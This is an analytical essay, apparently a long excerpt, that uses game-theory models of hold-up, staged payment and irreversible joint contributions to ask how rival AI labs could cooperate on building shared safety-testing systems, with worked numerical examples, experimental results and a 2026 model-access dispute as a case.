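| 0.7 | 0.86 | 8.6 | 15 | 21.4 |
| 0.65 | 0.92 | 4.6 | 29 | 11.5 |
| 0.6 or less | none | none | none | 0 |

When δ is low, A has to cut the project into more stages, and each stage is less likely to happen. At δ = 0.65, the labs need 29 stages to build most of the system and will probably stop within the first three. This matters for AI labs because a technological race can lower δ a good deal.

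At δ = 0.6 the rule requires q = 1, so the tranches would all be equal, and an endless series of equal tranches can't add up to 60. No other pattern works either, because to keep B paying, the discounted value of the remaining work would have to stay the same or grow from each stage to the next, which is impossible when the remaining work is running out. Pitchford and Snyder's model has the same cut-off. The builder invests something as long as the chance of a breakdown is below 1 − 1/u, where u is the value to the buyer of the first dollar invested. If that dollar is worth 1.67, the chance of a breakdown has to be below 40 percent, so the chance of survival has to be above 60 percent.

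### What A gets out of it

In this schedule A only breaks even, and B keeps the whole gain of 40. The same is true of Pitchford and Snyder's best outcome, where the buyer repays exactly what the builder spent. A lab might accept breaking even on a system it also wants for itself, but not on one it builds purely for a rival.

If A wants a profit, it has to invest more slowly. Let m be the amount B pays for each dollar A spends. The rule becomes q ≥ m/(vδ). If the labs share the gain of 40 equally, B pays 80 in total, so m is 1.33. With δ = 1, q rises to 0.8 and the largest first tranche falls from 24 to 12. Cooperation also becomes more fragile, now failing whenever δ is 0.8 or less, because a higher price increases what B saves by refusing to pay and reduces what it gains by continuing.

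The plan also requires B to believe that A will stop building if B doesn't pay. Suppose δ is 0.9 and B refuses to pay for the first tranche of 20. If A pauses for one stage and then continues anyway, B saves 20 and loses only 2 from getting the rest of the system one stage later, so B would refuse every time. A can still show the forgiveness that Askell and colleagues recommend by accepting a late payment without penalty, as long as it doesn't build again until the money arrives.

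Even then, staging makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each lab expects the other to quit, A builds nothing and B pays nothing, and neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Pitchford and Snyder acknowledge that their model allows this outcome as well as the cooperative one.

### Why nobody should know which tranche is the last

Suppose the labs agree on exactly five tranches of 12. Once A has built the fifth, B has no reason to pay because no more work is coming. A expects this, so it doesn't build the fifth. That makes the fourth tranche the last, and B has no reason to pay for that one either. The same reasoning rules out the third, second and first, so A builds nothing. Smaller tranches don't help, because B would have no reason to pay for the last one even if it were only 1. Pitchford and Snyder's model avoids this problem by setting no limit on the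 number of tranches, so the buyer always has future work to lose by refusing to pay.

In experiments, people tend to cooperate for longer than this reasoning predicts. Pitchford and Snyder mention the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. Backward reasoning implies that the first player should take the money at once, but in McKelvey and Palfrey's experiments, players usually passed for several rounds first. It is unclear whether rival companies with lawyers would cooperate as readily.

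As a solution, Pitchford and Snyder also suggest that the builder may be willing to do the last small piece of work for free. Suppose δ = 1 and A gives away the last 2.0 of work. That piece is worth about 3.3 to B, so B will pay up to 3.3 for the preceding tranche in order to reach it. Repeating this reasoning backwards shows that A can build the system in paid tranches of about 25.2, 15.1, 9.1, 5.4 and 3.3, followed by the free 2.0. The project then has a known end and only six stages, and this requires A to give away only about 3 percent of the work, measured by cost.

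Lab A still has to deliver the gift when nobody will pay for it. The Lab A described so far has no use for the system, so a promise to deliver would be hard to believe. A real lab would probably want to test its own models with the system too, which would give it a reason to finish.

Labs can also avoid having a last tranche. New models need new tests, so a testing system is never quite complete, and B always has the next year's updates to lose. This works better for a shared set of evaluations than for a building, which is eventually finished.

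### The cost of stopping to check

Every stage ends with an inspection, which costs money. Suppose B spends 1 each time it checks A's work. B gains two-thirds of a dollar on each dollar of a tranche, so it won't inspect a tranche smaller than 1.5. In the schedule with δ = 1, the sixth tranche is about 1.9 and the seventh about 1.1, so the labs can have at most six stages.

A limit of six tranches is a problem even if the labs are willing to leave the last few percent undone. Both labs can work out where the limit is, so the sixth tranche becomes a known last tranche and the plan unravels from the end. This is why Pitchford and Snyder describe costless checking as the crucial assumption of their model. The gift of a final piece would also help, provided it is large enough to be worth accepting.

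Inspection costs are a particular problem when δ is low. The 29 stages the labs need at δ = 0.65 would cost 29 to inspect, out of a total gain of 40. Inspecting a secure testing system might also require specialists with security clearance and might expose some of A's secrets to B. Labs would do better with a few milestones that are cheap to confirm, such as the system catching a set of deliberately flawed models, than with a detailed audit every month.

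Governments already buy construction work in a similar way. Pitchford and Snyder cite American contracts in which the buyer orders work in stages and can stop after any of them. The projects range from passenger rail in Atlanta to housing repairs in Baltimore. These contracts aren't a clean test of the theory, though, because the two sides can also go to court.

### When half a system is worth nothing

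So far, each tranche has been useful to B by itself. Suppose instead that the system does nothing until it is finished, and that A builds it in five tranches of 12, with B paying after each. After four tranches, B has paid 48 and has nothing it can use. The last tranche costs A 12 and is worth the full 100 to B. A can now refuse to finish unless B pays 50 or even 80 for it, so staging has exposed the buyer to hold-up instead of the builder.

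The labs should therefore divide the project into parts that work independently. A could deliver a set of hacking tests, then biology tests, then tests of whether a model deceives its operators, and B could use each set even if A never delivered the next. A secure building is much harder to divide. Pitchford and Snyder concede that their solution doesn't work for investments that can't be divided finely enough, which probably include much of the physical part of a testing facility.

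### When early stages protect the investor

In *Staged Financing*, Neher (1999) studies an entrepreneur who, once an investor has paid, can demand a larger share by threatening to leave a venture that may be worth little without him. Paying everything at the start may therefore be impossible, even for a good venture. Neher proposes paying in rounds, because the early rounds create collateral that supports the later ones.

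Suppose Lab A hires a small firm to write its testing software. In the first month everything useful is in the programmers' heads, and if they leave, A has nothing. A year later A has working, well-documented code and could pay someone else to finish it. The programmers' threat to leave is now much weaker, so A can safely put more money into the next round.

The two models lead to opposite advice about the size of the steps. Neher's instalments eventually grow and come to an end, while Pitchford and Snyder's shrink and may go on indefinitely. Pitchford and Snyder attribute the difference to collateral. Their builder has none, so its position worsens as the remaining work runs out, while the position of Neher's investor improves.

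How a lab should size its stages depends on what it still controls after each one. If A spends cash on computers in its own building, it keeps the computers, so it can make later stages larger. If A hands over its testing methods, B can keep using them after the relationship ends, and A can bargain only with the promise of future methods. A should then make the first stage the largest, within the limit set by q, and let the later ones shrink. Many joint projects would include both kinds of investment, and a single schedule would suit neither very well.

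### Paying in kind

Rival labs may prefer not to pay each other in cash. B could instead give A computing credits, access to B's models, engineers' time or reports of safety incidents.

Paying in kind can make larger tranches possible. Suppose A accepts computing credits at face value, and B can supply them for half that. The cost m of repaying each dollar falls to 0.5, and with δ = 1 the smallest workable q falls from 0.6 to 0.3. A's first tranche can then be 42. If B refuses to pay for it, B saves the 21 that the credits would have cost it, but loses another 18 of work that would have been worth 30 to it and cost it 9, a net loss of 21 that cancels the saving. Labs that can each supply something for less than it is worth to the other can therefore move faster than labs that settle in cash.

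It is hard to know when B has really paid. Credits count as payment only once A has used them, since B could cancel the rest. If B promises a year of model access but can end it next week, the promise is worth very little as payment for work A has already done, so A should count only the access it has had so far. When B lends A an engineer, only the hours already worked count as payment for a tranche.

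Unlike credits, incident reports can't be taken back once B has shared them, but B might send 20 dull ones and withhold the one that would have helped A most. Credits have a price list, while A can't tell what a report is worth until it has read it. It would make sense to use credits for the large early tranches and reports for the small later ones, where misjudging their value would do less harm.

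### The buyer can become dependent too

B also invests as the project goes on. Suppose it spends 10 adapting its models and release procedures to A's tests. Switching to another supplier with equally good tests at the same price would require B to spend another 10, so A can raise its price by almost 10 before B leaves. The more of A's tranches B adopts, the more it may have spent fitting them into its own work. If both labs have to contribute to the system itself, each is both a builder and a buyer.

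Xie (2026) models a closely related problem in *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*. Developers build AI agents on another company's platform. They connect the agents to tools, test them and build up a record of completed tasks. The platform can then raise its fees or send work to its own agents. Developers who expect this invest less, which also hurts the platform because it has fewer useful agents to offer its customers.

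The platform could address this by promising fixed terms, but Xie points out that some changes are good, because costs change and a tool may turn out to be unsafe. This matters especially for frontier models. A lab that has promised a partner permanent access still needs to be able to end that access if the model turns out to be dangerous, and the partner can't easily tell whether the safety reason is real or an excuse.

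Xie's alternative is portability, a developer's right to take some of what it has built to a competing platform. The first platform can still change its terms, but it can't take the whole value of the developer's investment, because the developer can leave with part of it. For B, this would mean keeping its test results and settings in a format that other testing systems accept. That only helps if another system exists and the people running it trust the results. Portability can also help rivals free ride on the original platform's investment and can expose private information. For results about a model's most dangerous abilities, the labs may reasonably decide that the risk of a leak is worse than some dependence on A.

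### OpenAI, SpaceX and Cursor

A commercial dispute in 2026 showed that a lab can decide to withdraw access to its models. Cursor is a coding tool that uses AI models from several companies, including OpenAI. Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters that SpaceX, which already owned Elon Musk's lab xAI, announced in June that it would buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in stock and completed the purchase in August. On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November, 76 days later, and that Cursor would get none of its future models. OpenAI and SpaceX were not running a joint safety project, so the case doesn't show whether labs will cooperate on safety.

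OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service, because Twitter had broken a contract after Musk bought it and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. According to AI Central's *Access Revoked*, that admission was about using OpenAI's models to generate training data, which Musk called standard practice in the industry. OpenAI therefore also risked an irreversible loss, because it can close an account but can't take back answers that a rival has already used to train a model.

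OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners. In a joint safety project, a lab could similarly agree to share its methods with a small partner, only for its fiercest competitor to buy that partner a year later. A right to leave at that point protects the lab that shared its methods. But it also puts at risk any partner that has built something around the arrangement, including any that had no say in the sale.

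Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform as "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He added that OpenAI's models served only about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic. Programmers could also have kept using them by paying OpenAI directly, and on the same day Anthropic promised more computing power for its own models in Cursor. These alternatives made Cursor hard to hold up. A testing system built around one lab's unreleased models would have no alternatives, because only that lab can provide those models.

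When the November deadline came, OpenAI extended it. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement, and OpenAI's models stayed in the tool, which SpaceX had by then renamed Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, reports that the agreement strengthens the protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. OpenAI threatened to leave and then got better terms, which looks a little like hold-up. It would look the same if OpenAI had really been worried about misuse and SpaceX had reassured it. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, so outsiders can't tell what either side gave up.

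For planning, the length of the notice period matters more than who was right. Suppose Lab A spends 9 connecting its testing system to Lab B's models, and the access is then worth 3 a month to A. A needs three months to recover its money. If B can leave with 76 days' notice and gives it on the day A finishes, A gets back about 7.5 and loses 1.5. A could ask for a longer notice period, or spend 6 first and recover that before spending the rest.

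Companies that buy computing power already limit their exposure in this way. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) describes an agreement under which Reflection, a start-up that builds open models, pays SpaceX's AI division $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029, a total of $6.3 billion. After the first three months, either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Each side could therefore count on only about $900 million of the deal at the start, and can count on only about the next $450 million after those three months. The monthly payments don't need to shrink, because each one covers a service that Reflection uses as it goes, and if Reflection leaves, SpaceX can rent the same chips to someone else.

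## When every lab must contribute, does it help that contributions cannot be withdrawn?

Labs that jointly fund a facility both pay for it and use it, and each would like the others to pay more. Suppose a testing facility costs 100 and is worth 70 to each of two labs, but only once it is finished. Neither lab will build it alone, because it would spend 100 to get 70. If both pay 50 at the same moment, each gains 20, and a lab that withheld its share would lose that gain. If neither pays, neither does better by paying alone. Both outcomes are stable, so the labs are in a stag hunt. Georgiadis and Powell (2019) explain in their lecture notes that economists model open-source software and fundraising campaigns as projects of this kind, which produce value only when complete.

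Suppose the labs can pay whenever they like, with no refunds. Once 30 has been paid, the remaining 70 equals one lab's benefit from the facility. Once 31 has been paid, either lab would rather pay the last 69 than go without. Each knows this about the other, so each has a reason to wait. This holds whoever paid the 31, because the money can't be recovered and both labs now compare a cost of 69 with a benefit of 70. Before anyone had paid, a lab that refused to contribute could expect to get nothing. After a deposit of 31, it can hope that the other lab will pay the rest, so a deposit meant to get the project started weakens each lab's reason to pay its half.

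### Taking turns

*Joint Projects without Commitment* (Admati and Perry, 1991) studies partners who take turns making contributions they cannot withdraw until a project is complete. It finds that the partners may fail to complete a project even when its total value to them exceeds its cost. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) describes the most extreme case, in which nobody contributes because no partner would be willing to complete the project alone.

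We can see why by working backwards from the last payment for the 100/70 facility, with a δ of 0.9 from one turn to the next. When 7 is left to pay, the lab whose turn it is gains 70 − 7 = 63 by finishing now and 0.9 × 70 = 63 by waiting for the other lab to finish. It will therefore pay at most 7 to finish.

One turn earlier, a lab can pay x to bring the remaining cost down to 7. The other lab then finishes, and the first lab's gain is 63 − x. If the first lab passes instead, the other lab pays x and the first lab pays the final 7 two turns from now, which is worth 0.81 × 63, or about 51. So the first lab will pay up to about 12. By the same reasoning, the most a lab will pay is 9.7 one turn before that, and 7.9 two turns before. Each of these amounts is 0.81 times the amount for the next turn, and their total never exceeds 70, however many turns there are.

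In this game a lab pays only to avoid delay, and the most it can lose from delay is 70, the facility's value to it. No lab therefore makes the first payment toward a facility that costs 100. If Lab A did pay 40, the labs would finish the other 60 in ten more contributions, but after the delay and its further payments, A's position would be worth only about 10.5, less than the 40 it had paid.

Admati and Perry contrast this with a "subscription game", in which partners pay only if and when their promised contributions cover the cost. The partners then reach an efficient outcome. The facility and its value to each lab can be the same in both games, and the only difference is when the money becomes unrecoverable. A conditional pledge works on the same principle.

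### Who gains from paying first?

A lab that can pay first and then convincingly refuse to pay more is in a much stronger position than the partners in Admati and Perry's model. In the 100/70 example, A could pay 31 and commit the rest of its budget elsewhere. B would then pay 69, leaving A with a gain of 39 and B with a gain of 1. The labs still get their facility, but B may not want to work with A again.

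*Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (Varian, 1994) showed that when a good comes in any quantity, contributors who choose in turn can buy less in total than if they chose at the same time. Take hours of safety testing that benefit both labs no matter who pays. Suppose A would buy 100 hours if it were paying alone, and B would buy 60. If they choose at the same time, A buys 100 and B buys none, because it already has more than it would pay for. If A chooses first, it can buy none and leave B to buy 60. A loses 40 hours of testing but saves the cost of 100, which may well be worth it. If B chooses first, it buys none and A still buys 100. So choosing in turn lowers the total only when the lab that cares more about testing goes first.

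Varian also found that if the two could bid for the right to go first, the one that values the good less would win. In the example, by going first A would save the price of 100 hours but lose 40 hours that were each worth at least their price to it, so it would gain at most the price of 60 hours. B would save the price of 60 hours and also get 40 extra hours, so it can always outbid A. This is fairly reassuring, since the total doesn't fall when B goes first.

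People don't follow this theory exactly. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2009) tested it on pairs of people and confirmed that they contributed less in total when one went first. But going first didn't bring the predicted advantage. Some people who went second punished a low first contribution by giving less than was best for themselves, which led those who went first to give more than predicted. In a related experiment, *Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2010), people chose when to contribute, and they avoided the harmful order in which the person who values the good more commits first to a low contribution.

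Varian mostly assumes that both sides know what the good is worth to each of them. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2005) consider a case where one donor knows how good a charity is and the others don't. The others copy the informed donor, so she has a reason to give whenever giving is efficient. Lab A might similarly have tried a set of test methods on its own models before proposing a joint facility. If A then pays early, B has some evidence that the methods work, but only if A can't take the payment back.

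An early contribution can also be a sign that others will join. In Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, early participation raises everyone's expectation of success and brings in people who would otherwise have stayed out, while a slow start can lower expectations until the project fails. People also have a reason to delay so they can see how many others take part. A prominent lab that pays first could therefore help a project a lot, provided its payment isn't so small that it looks like an attempt to leave the cost to others.

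### Paying at the same time

In *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*, Marx and Matthews (2000) model partners who can contribute any amount in every round and see only the group's total after each round. The partners can complete the project this way if they have enough rounds, they value the project similarly, and either they are patient or the rounds are short.

Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007) illustrate this with a small version of the model in *Giving Little by Little*. Three people each have 6 chips. A chip is worth 10 cents to its owner if she keeps it, or 5 cents to each of the three if she gives it to the group. The project is complete when the group has given 12 chips, and each person then gets a 10-cent bonus on top of the 60 cents from those chips.

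Giving a chip costs a person 5 cents after she counts her own benefit from it, so she will give at most 2 chips to secure the bonus. If there is only one round, three people giving 2 chips each can't reach 12, so nobody gives anything. With four rounds, each can give one chip per round and stop if the group's total falls short. Someone who keeps to this plan gets 90 cents. If she stops in the first round, the others stop too and she gets 70. She gets 75, 80 or 85 if she stops in the second, third or fourth round.

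A known last round would normally make a plan like this unravel from the end. The bonus prevents that by making the last chip worth giving, even though no one can punish a person who withholds it. The free final piece in Pitchford and Snyder's solution to hold-up serves the same purpose.

In the 100/70 facility, the bonus for completion is the whole 70. Two labs that pay at the same moment can fund it in a single round, because each pays 50 and gains 70. They need to agree on a date, but they don't need stages. Splitting the payments would only give each lab a chance to wait for the other to finish.

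### Why did people give more over four rounds?

Duffy and colleagues recruited 240 people to play this game. Some played with one round and others with four, either with or without the bonus. Each person played 15 games, with new partners each time. The theory predicts that without a bonus nobody will give anything, however many rounds there are.

| Version | Average chips given per group | Groups that reached 12 chips |
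|---|---|---|
| One round, bonus | 3.02 | None |
| Four rounds, bonus | 6.51 | More than 10% |
| One round, no bonus | 2.65 | 0.3% |
| Four rounds, no bonus | 5.16 | 6% |

Playing four rounds roughly doubled contributions, with or without the bonus. People also seemed to respond to each other. In the four-round game with a bonus, they gave something 38 percent of the time if the others had just given, and 14 percent if they hadn't. This looks like good evidence for an idea that Duffy and colleagues trace to the economist Thomas Schelling. He argued in 1960 that dividing a large contribution into small ones lets each side test the other while risking little.

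Another 60 people then played four rounds with no bonus, and learned what the others had given only after the game ended. Their groups gave 4.15 chips on average, significantly more than in the single round and not significantly less than the 5.16 that groups gave when they could see the running total. Since giving also rose when nobody could check on their partners, the ability to check can't explain the rise.

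Duffy and colleagues suggest a more mundane explanation, which is that four rounds give people four chances to contribute by mistake, and nobody can take a chip back. In every version with four rounds, about 10 to 15 percent of people gave something even when the others had just given nothing. Some may have been trying to restart cooperation, but that would not explain why people also did this when they couldn't see the total. The researchers also note that 6 chips may be too few for people to signal clearly to each other.

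The experiment is weak evidence that contributing in stages would raise labs' contributions, because a lab's finance department is unlikely to contribute $10 million by mistake four times. Groups also gave less as they gained experience. In the four-round game with a bonus, the average group gave 8.43 chips in the first five games and 4.97 in the last five.

### Cooperation that can rise but never fall

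Lockwood and Thomas remove both the last round and the bonus. In each period, two players choose how much to cooperate, and neither can choose less than in the period before. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff and raises the other's.

Write π(own level, partner's level) for what a lab earns in one period, and c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on for the levels that both labs are meant to reach. A lab takes step t if

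π(cₜ₋₁, cₜ)/(1 − δ) ≤ π(cₜ, cₜ) + δπ(cₜ₊₁, cₜ₊₁) + δ²π(cₜ₊₂, cₜ₊₂) + …

The left side is what the lab earns by skipping the step. It stays at its old level and keeps the benefit of its partner's latest step forever, but the partner never takes another. The right side is what it earns if both carry on. Subtracting π(cₜ, cₜ)/(1 − δ), the value of stopping together after this step, from both sides gives

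**[π(cₜ₋₁, cₜ) − π(cₜ, cₜ)]/(1 − δ) ≤ δ[π(cₜ₊₁, cₜ₊₁) − π(cₜ, cₜ)] + δ²[π(cₜ₊₂, cₜ₊₂) − π(cₜ, cₜ)] + …**

The left side is now the cost of this step, and the right side is the gain from all later ones. The labs can't go straight to full cooperation, and there can't be a last step, because in either case there would be no later gains to lose.

Suppose now that the facility is useful from the first dollar, as this model requires, and that each dollar spent by either lab is worth 70 cents to both, up to a total of 100. The benefit ratio v is then 0.7. A lab loses a net 30 cents on each dollar it spends and gains 70 cents from each dollar its partner spends. On the best path the labs can sustain, the amount a lab would save by skipping a step equals its discounted gain from the partner's next step, so 0.3 × this step = δ × 0.7 × the next step. Each step is therefore (1 − v)/(vδ) times the one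 before. This is the tranche rule for a builder and a buyer, with 1 − v in place of 1 because each lab now benefits from its own spending.

With δ = 0.9, each lab pays 26.2, 12.5, 5.9 and 2.8 in the first four steps, which builds about 95 percent of the facility. If B skips the first step, A loses only 7.9, because it still gets benefits worth 70 percent of what it spent. With δ = 0.5, the first payment falls to 7.1 and the labs need 15 steps to build 90 percent. If δ is 0.43 or less, neither lab pays anything. Lockwood and Thomas prove that there is no partial cooperation below this cut-off, which is (1 − v)/v.

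A different problem appears when the benefits of cooperation taper off instead of stopping at a fixed total. In an example from Lockwood and Thomas, a lab's payoff is its partner's level minus half the square of its own. Both labs would do best at a level of 1. With δ = 0.8, they start at 0.4, rise to 0.5, 0.56 and 0.59, reach about 0.69 after ten steps, and never get past 0.8. As they approach 1, a further step by both labs gains each almost nothing, while a lab that skips a step still saves its full cost. At 0.8 the labs would earn 96 percent of the maximum, so they probably lose more from the slow climb than from never reaching 1.

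In the version where every dollar is useful up to a fixed total, patient players who take turns do almost as well as players who move together. Taking turns is much more harmful in Admati and Perry's game, where the project is worth nothing until it is complete. So labs that have to pay in turn, perhaps because their budget years differ, should choose projects that are useful before they are complete. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided both problems when they tested each other's models, because they ran the tests over the same few weeks and each test was useful by itself.

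### Losing a threat and gaining a guarantee

When labs can't withdraw their contributions, they have a weaker threat against cheating. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, a lab can respond to cheating by ending all cooperation. If it can't take back what it has given, it can only refuse to give more. But each lab is also guaranteed that its partner's past contributions will stay.

In Lockwood and Thomas's model, losing the threat of withdrawal matters more. They also studied players who could lower their cooperation by a small percentage each period. This made cheating more profitable, because a cheat could reduce its cooperation instead of just not raising it. But it also made punishment more severe, and this effect was larger, so the players could sustain more cooperation. Players who were patient enough could even cooperate fully right away.

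Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2014), in *Dynamic Free Riding with Irreversible Investments*, find that a guarantee against withdrawal can matter more. In their model, people divide their income in every period between themselves and a lasting public good, such as a road. The important assumption is that each person's decision depends only on how much of the good already exists, not on who paid for it. If people can also take money out, they have little reason to put any in, because a contribution today leads everyone to contribute less or withdraw more tomorrow. If nobody can take money out, a contribution permanently adds to the stock.

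A simplified version gives exact figures. Let n people each get a benefit of α√g per period from a stock of size g. The stock settles at

- [αn/2(n − δ)]² if people can withdraw,
- [α/2(1 − δ)]² if they can't,
- [αn/2(1 − δ)]² if they do what is best for the group.

With n = 3, α = 4 and δ = 0.75, the stock is about 7 when contributions can be withdrawn and 64 when they cannot, while the best level is 576. Irreversibility makes the stock nine times as large, but still only a ninth of the best level. One person alone would also build exactly 64, so irreversibility stops people from drawing down the stock but does not make them contribute for each other's benefit.

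The prediction reverses if people do respond to who contributed. If they are patient enough and can withdraw, they can sustain the best path by threatening to run the stock down if anyone cheats. If they can't withdraw, the threat to stop adding to the stock is too weak to sustain that path, because the existing stock remains. Labs would therefore do better to keep the right to withdraw if they could see who had cheated and were willing to act on it. If they couldn't see who had cheated, or were likely to withdraw heavily from a common fund whenever it grew large, they would do better to make contributions permanent.

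### What people did with a stock they could raid

In *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem*, Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016) tested these two predictions against each other in a laboratory. They recruited 129 students at Caltech and Columbia and put them in groups of three or five. In each period, members of three-person groups each had 20 units to keep or invest, and members of five-person groups each had 16. In half of the sessions, people could also withdraw up to an equal share of the stock. After each period, the game had a three-in-four chance of continuing. Everyone played ten games and could see what each member of the group had invested.

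The table compares the median observed stock in periods 9 to 11 with the stock predicted for people who respond only to its size.

| Group size | Could people withdraw? | Predicted stock | Observed stock | Best the group could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 7 | 16 | 576 |
| 5 | Yes | 6 | 26 | 800 |
| 3 | No | 44 | 306 | 576 |
| 5 | No | 42 | 350 | 800 |

Groups that couldn't withdraw contributions built up more than ten times as much as groups that could. This strongly favours guaranteeing that contributions stay in over letting members threaten to withdraw them. People who could have used that threat to keep each other contributing mostly ran down the stock instead.

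Part of the gap arose because only some groups could undo their early investments. In every version, people began by investing much more than predicted, with a median of 10 to 15 units each instead of less than 4. Where withdrawals were allowed, they made up 28 percent of decisions in groups of three and 36 percent in groups of five. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the groups that couldn't withdraw had a stock above 64, the level at which they should have stopped, by the end of the second period, and they kept adding to it. The gap also widened with experience. Groups that couldn't withdraw built more in later games than in earlier ones, while groups that could withdraw built about the same.

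Besides responding to the size of the stock, people invested more after their group had invested more, and this link was roughly five times as strong when nobody could withdraw. Battaglini and colleagues think that attempts to sustain cooperation probably explain some of the high investment in those groups. People seem to have found it easier to use a promise to keep investing than a threat to withdraw.

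One reason may be that the threat could not target a single member. A player could only invest less or withdraw, and either hurt the whole group. Labs that share a facility would have the same problem. If Lab A withdraws its engineers because Lab B has stopped paying, it also harms Lab C, which has done nothing wrong. Lab A can target B more precisely by cutting off B's access to A's own models while leaving C's access alone.

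This suggests making contributions of cash and equipment permanent, so that no lab could take them back after a quarrel, while letting each lab withdraw model access or computing credits from a partner that missed a payment. The labs would have to limit that right to missed payments, or a lab could use it to extract concessions from partners that had paid in full.

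## Does starting small build trust between rivals?

In the models of hold-up and joint funding, each lab knows what the others want. In practice, a lab has to guess, because a partner that plans to learn what it can and leave will make the same promises at the start as one that plans to finish the joint project.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued for dividing a large contribution into small ones. He imagined two parties who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did too. If they pay in many small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment. He advised using this method to create a continuing relationship where none exists, so that each side always has something to lose by cheating.

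Watson developed the idea in two papers, *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002). In his models, some partners gain from lasting cooperation while others would rather betray their partner, and neither partner knows which kind the other is. The stakes start low and rise over time. Watson found that two trustworthy partners can work up to full cooperation however suspicious they are at first, as long as they start small enough.

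### A 30 percent chance of an untrustworthy partner

Suppose Lab A is thinking of staking $100 million on a project with Lab B. A gains 40 cents on every dollar if B does its part, but loses its stake if B cheats. A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B is untrustworthy.

If A stakes everything at once, it has a 70 percent chance of gaining $40 million and a 30 percent chance of losing $100 million. On average it loses $2 million (28 − 30), so it doesn't invest.

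Suppose instead that A stakes $10 million first, and the other $90 million only if B has done its part. Assume for now that an untrustworthy B cheats at the first opportunity. A loses an average of $0.2 million in the first stage (2.8 − 3), but learns whether B is trustworthy. There is a 70% chance that it is, in which case A continues and gains another $36 million, so the second stage adds an average of $25.2 million. The whole plan therefore has an expected value of $25 million, and the expected loss from an untrustworthy partner falls from $30 million to $3 million.

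The first stage is still a losing bet by itself, and A makes it only for the information.

Delaying the second stage to get that information lowers the plan's value from $25 million to $22.5 million if δ is 0.9. When A already trusts B, the delay can cost more than the test saves. In this example, A should skip the test if it thinks the chance that B will cheat is below about 4 percent.

### Why would a dishonest lab fail the first test?

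The example works only because the untrustworthy lab cheats straight away, which it has little reason to do. Suppose B gains 60 cents for each dollar of A's stake when it cheats. It would get $6 million by cheating in the first stage, or $54 million by behaving well and then cheating in the second. B therefore behaves well in the first stage, just as an honest partner would, so A still thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B will cheat. The second stage would lose A $1.8 million on average (25.2 − 27), so A should stop after the pilot, even though it succeeded.

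Whether a dishonest partner waits depends on how fast the stakes rise. A simplified version of the comparison gives a rule. Let k be what B gains by cheating and h what it gains by doing its part, both for each dollar of A's stake. The stake grows by a factor of g from one stage to the next. Cheating now earns B k, while behaving for one more stage and then cheating earns it h + δgk. B cheats now if

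**g ≤ (1 − h/k)/δ.**

For k = 0.6, the table shows how fast A can raise the stakes while still giving B a reason to reveal itself immediately.

| What B gains per dollar by doing its part (h) | B's discount factor (δ) | Fastest growth per stage | Further stages to get from $10 million to $90 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 0.9 | None | Not possible |
| Nothing | 0.9 | 1.11 times | 21 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 2 times | 4 |
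| A loss of 30 cents | 0.9 | 1.67 times | 5 |

In the first row, B profits even while it behaves well, so it will keep doing so for as long as the stakes keep rising. In the last row, good behaviour is a heavy burden for B, and A can learn what it needs to know in a few stages. The early steps should therefore be harder on a lab that intends to defect than on one that doesn't. A $10 million payment costs both kinds of lab the same amount. An outside inspection mostly means some lost time and inconvenience for an honest lab, but it could expose a lab that has hidden a serious failure.

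In the model of a builder and a buyer, impatience (a low δ) made cooperation harder. When partners start small, impatience also helps, because a dishonest partner reveals itself sooner. A technological race probably has both effects, so it may expose dishonest partners quickly but make it harder for honest ones to finish anything.

In Watson's models, either side may be untrustworthy. A lab that waits to cheat until the stakes are higher risks being cheated first, which gives it another reason to cheat early. After a few good stages, though, two trustworthy labs will want to go straight to full stakes. A dishonest lab that expects this only has to behave until then. Labs should therefore agree on a schedule at the start and keep to it even when things are going well, unless they have learned something that a patient cheat couldn't have faked.

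### What happened in experiments

*One Step at a Time* (Ye et al., 2020) compared a gradual rise in stakes with a sudden one. People played in small groups, and a contribution paid off only if every member contributed. Some groups faced a high stake from the beginning, some started with a low stake and jumped to the high one after a few periods, and others climbed to it step by step. The groups that climbed step by step coordinated at the high stake most often. The groups that jumped had also started low, so a low start alone can't explain the result, and the size of the later steps mattered too.

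That game is a stag hunt. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) tested the harder case, the prisoner's dilemma, in *Building Rational Cooperation*. Pairs played two games in a row. The experimenters kept the total stakes the same and varied how they were split between the games. Pairs did better when the first game had the smaller stakes. In the model behind the experiment, people differ in how willing they are to cooperate and can't see how willing others are, so the first game helps each player judge whether to cooperate in the second.

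Labs can also start with few members instead of small sums. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), Weber used a game in which each person chooses a level of effort and everyone's earnings depend on the lowest choice. Groups that start large nearly always end up with very little effort, because one cautious member wastes everyone else's effort. Weber began with small groups, which coordinate more easily, and added people who knew how the group had behaved. Some of these groups still had a high level of effort after growing to 12 people.

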